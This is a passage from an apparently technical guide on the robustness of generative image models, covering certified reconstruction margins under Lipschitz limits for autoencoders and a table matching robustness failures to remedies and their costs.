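If a and b are both 2, the noise has a total length ‖σ‖ of 1, r is 8 and q is 0.5, the guaranteed margin is 1. For a handwritten digit of 784 pixels, that is a change of about 9 grey levels per pixel. If a rises to 3, the number under the square root becomes negative and the formula gives no guarantee. Barrett and colleagues also derive a second bound and use the larger of the two.

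The limits can make clean reconstructions worse. With a = 2, two images 20 apart need codes at least 10 apart, but two random codes in a ten-dimensional code space are typically only about 4.5 apart. The model has to use improbable codes or make the two reconstructions more alike, and either lowers the evidence lower bound. Barrett and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fixing the encoder noise does little harm, but that evidence doesn't show how much harm small Lipschitz constants do. A tester should plot the bound on clean images against a and b before choosing a margin.

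The guarantee covers reconstructions only, so the likelihood score still needs its own test.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on which test the model failed. No remedy is needed if random noise lowers the score by no more than the intended use allows.

| Failure found | Remedy to try first | Cost to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise lowers the score too much | Noise-conditional training, with several schedules | Clean NLL |
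| A worst-case search changes a flow's score | Hybrid adversarial training | Clean NLL, samples and training time |
| A worst-case search changes an autoencoder's reconstruction | Lipschitz limits | Clean evidence lower bound and sharpness |
| Autoregressive samples drift into nonsense | Distribution smoothing, or noise-conditional training with refinement | Clean NLL and sampling time |
| A flow diverges or overfits in training | Added noise, with a sweep over its strength | Loss of fine detail |
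| A flow fails the round trip | Layers with limits on stretching in both directions | Clean NLL and training time |

None of these experiments tests whether a remedy changes how the model ranks familiar images against unfamiliar ones, so an anomaly detector's ranking needs to be retested after retraining.

Every comparison should report the clean score, the noisy score and the sample quality, both for the model and for a control that has the same network, ordinary training and its own best settings. Both models should use the same sampler, or each should be tested with both samplers. On CIFAR-10, Li and Kluger's variance-exploding version has the best clean score of their four models, which would suit a compression program. Their variance-preserving version has the best noisy scores and the best FID, which would suit an image generator.
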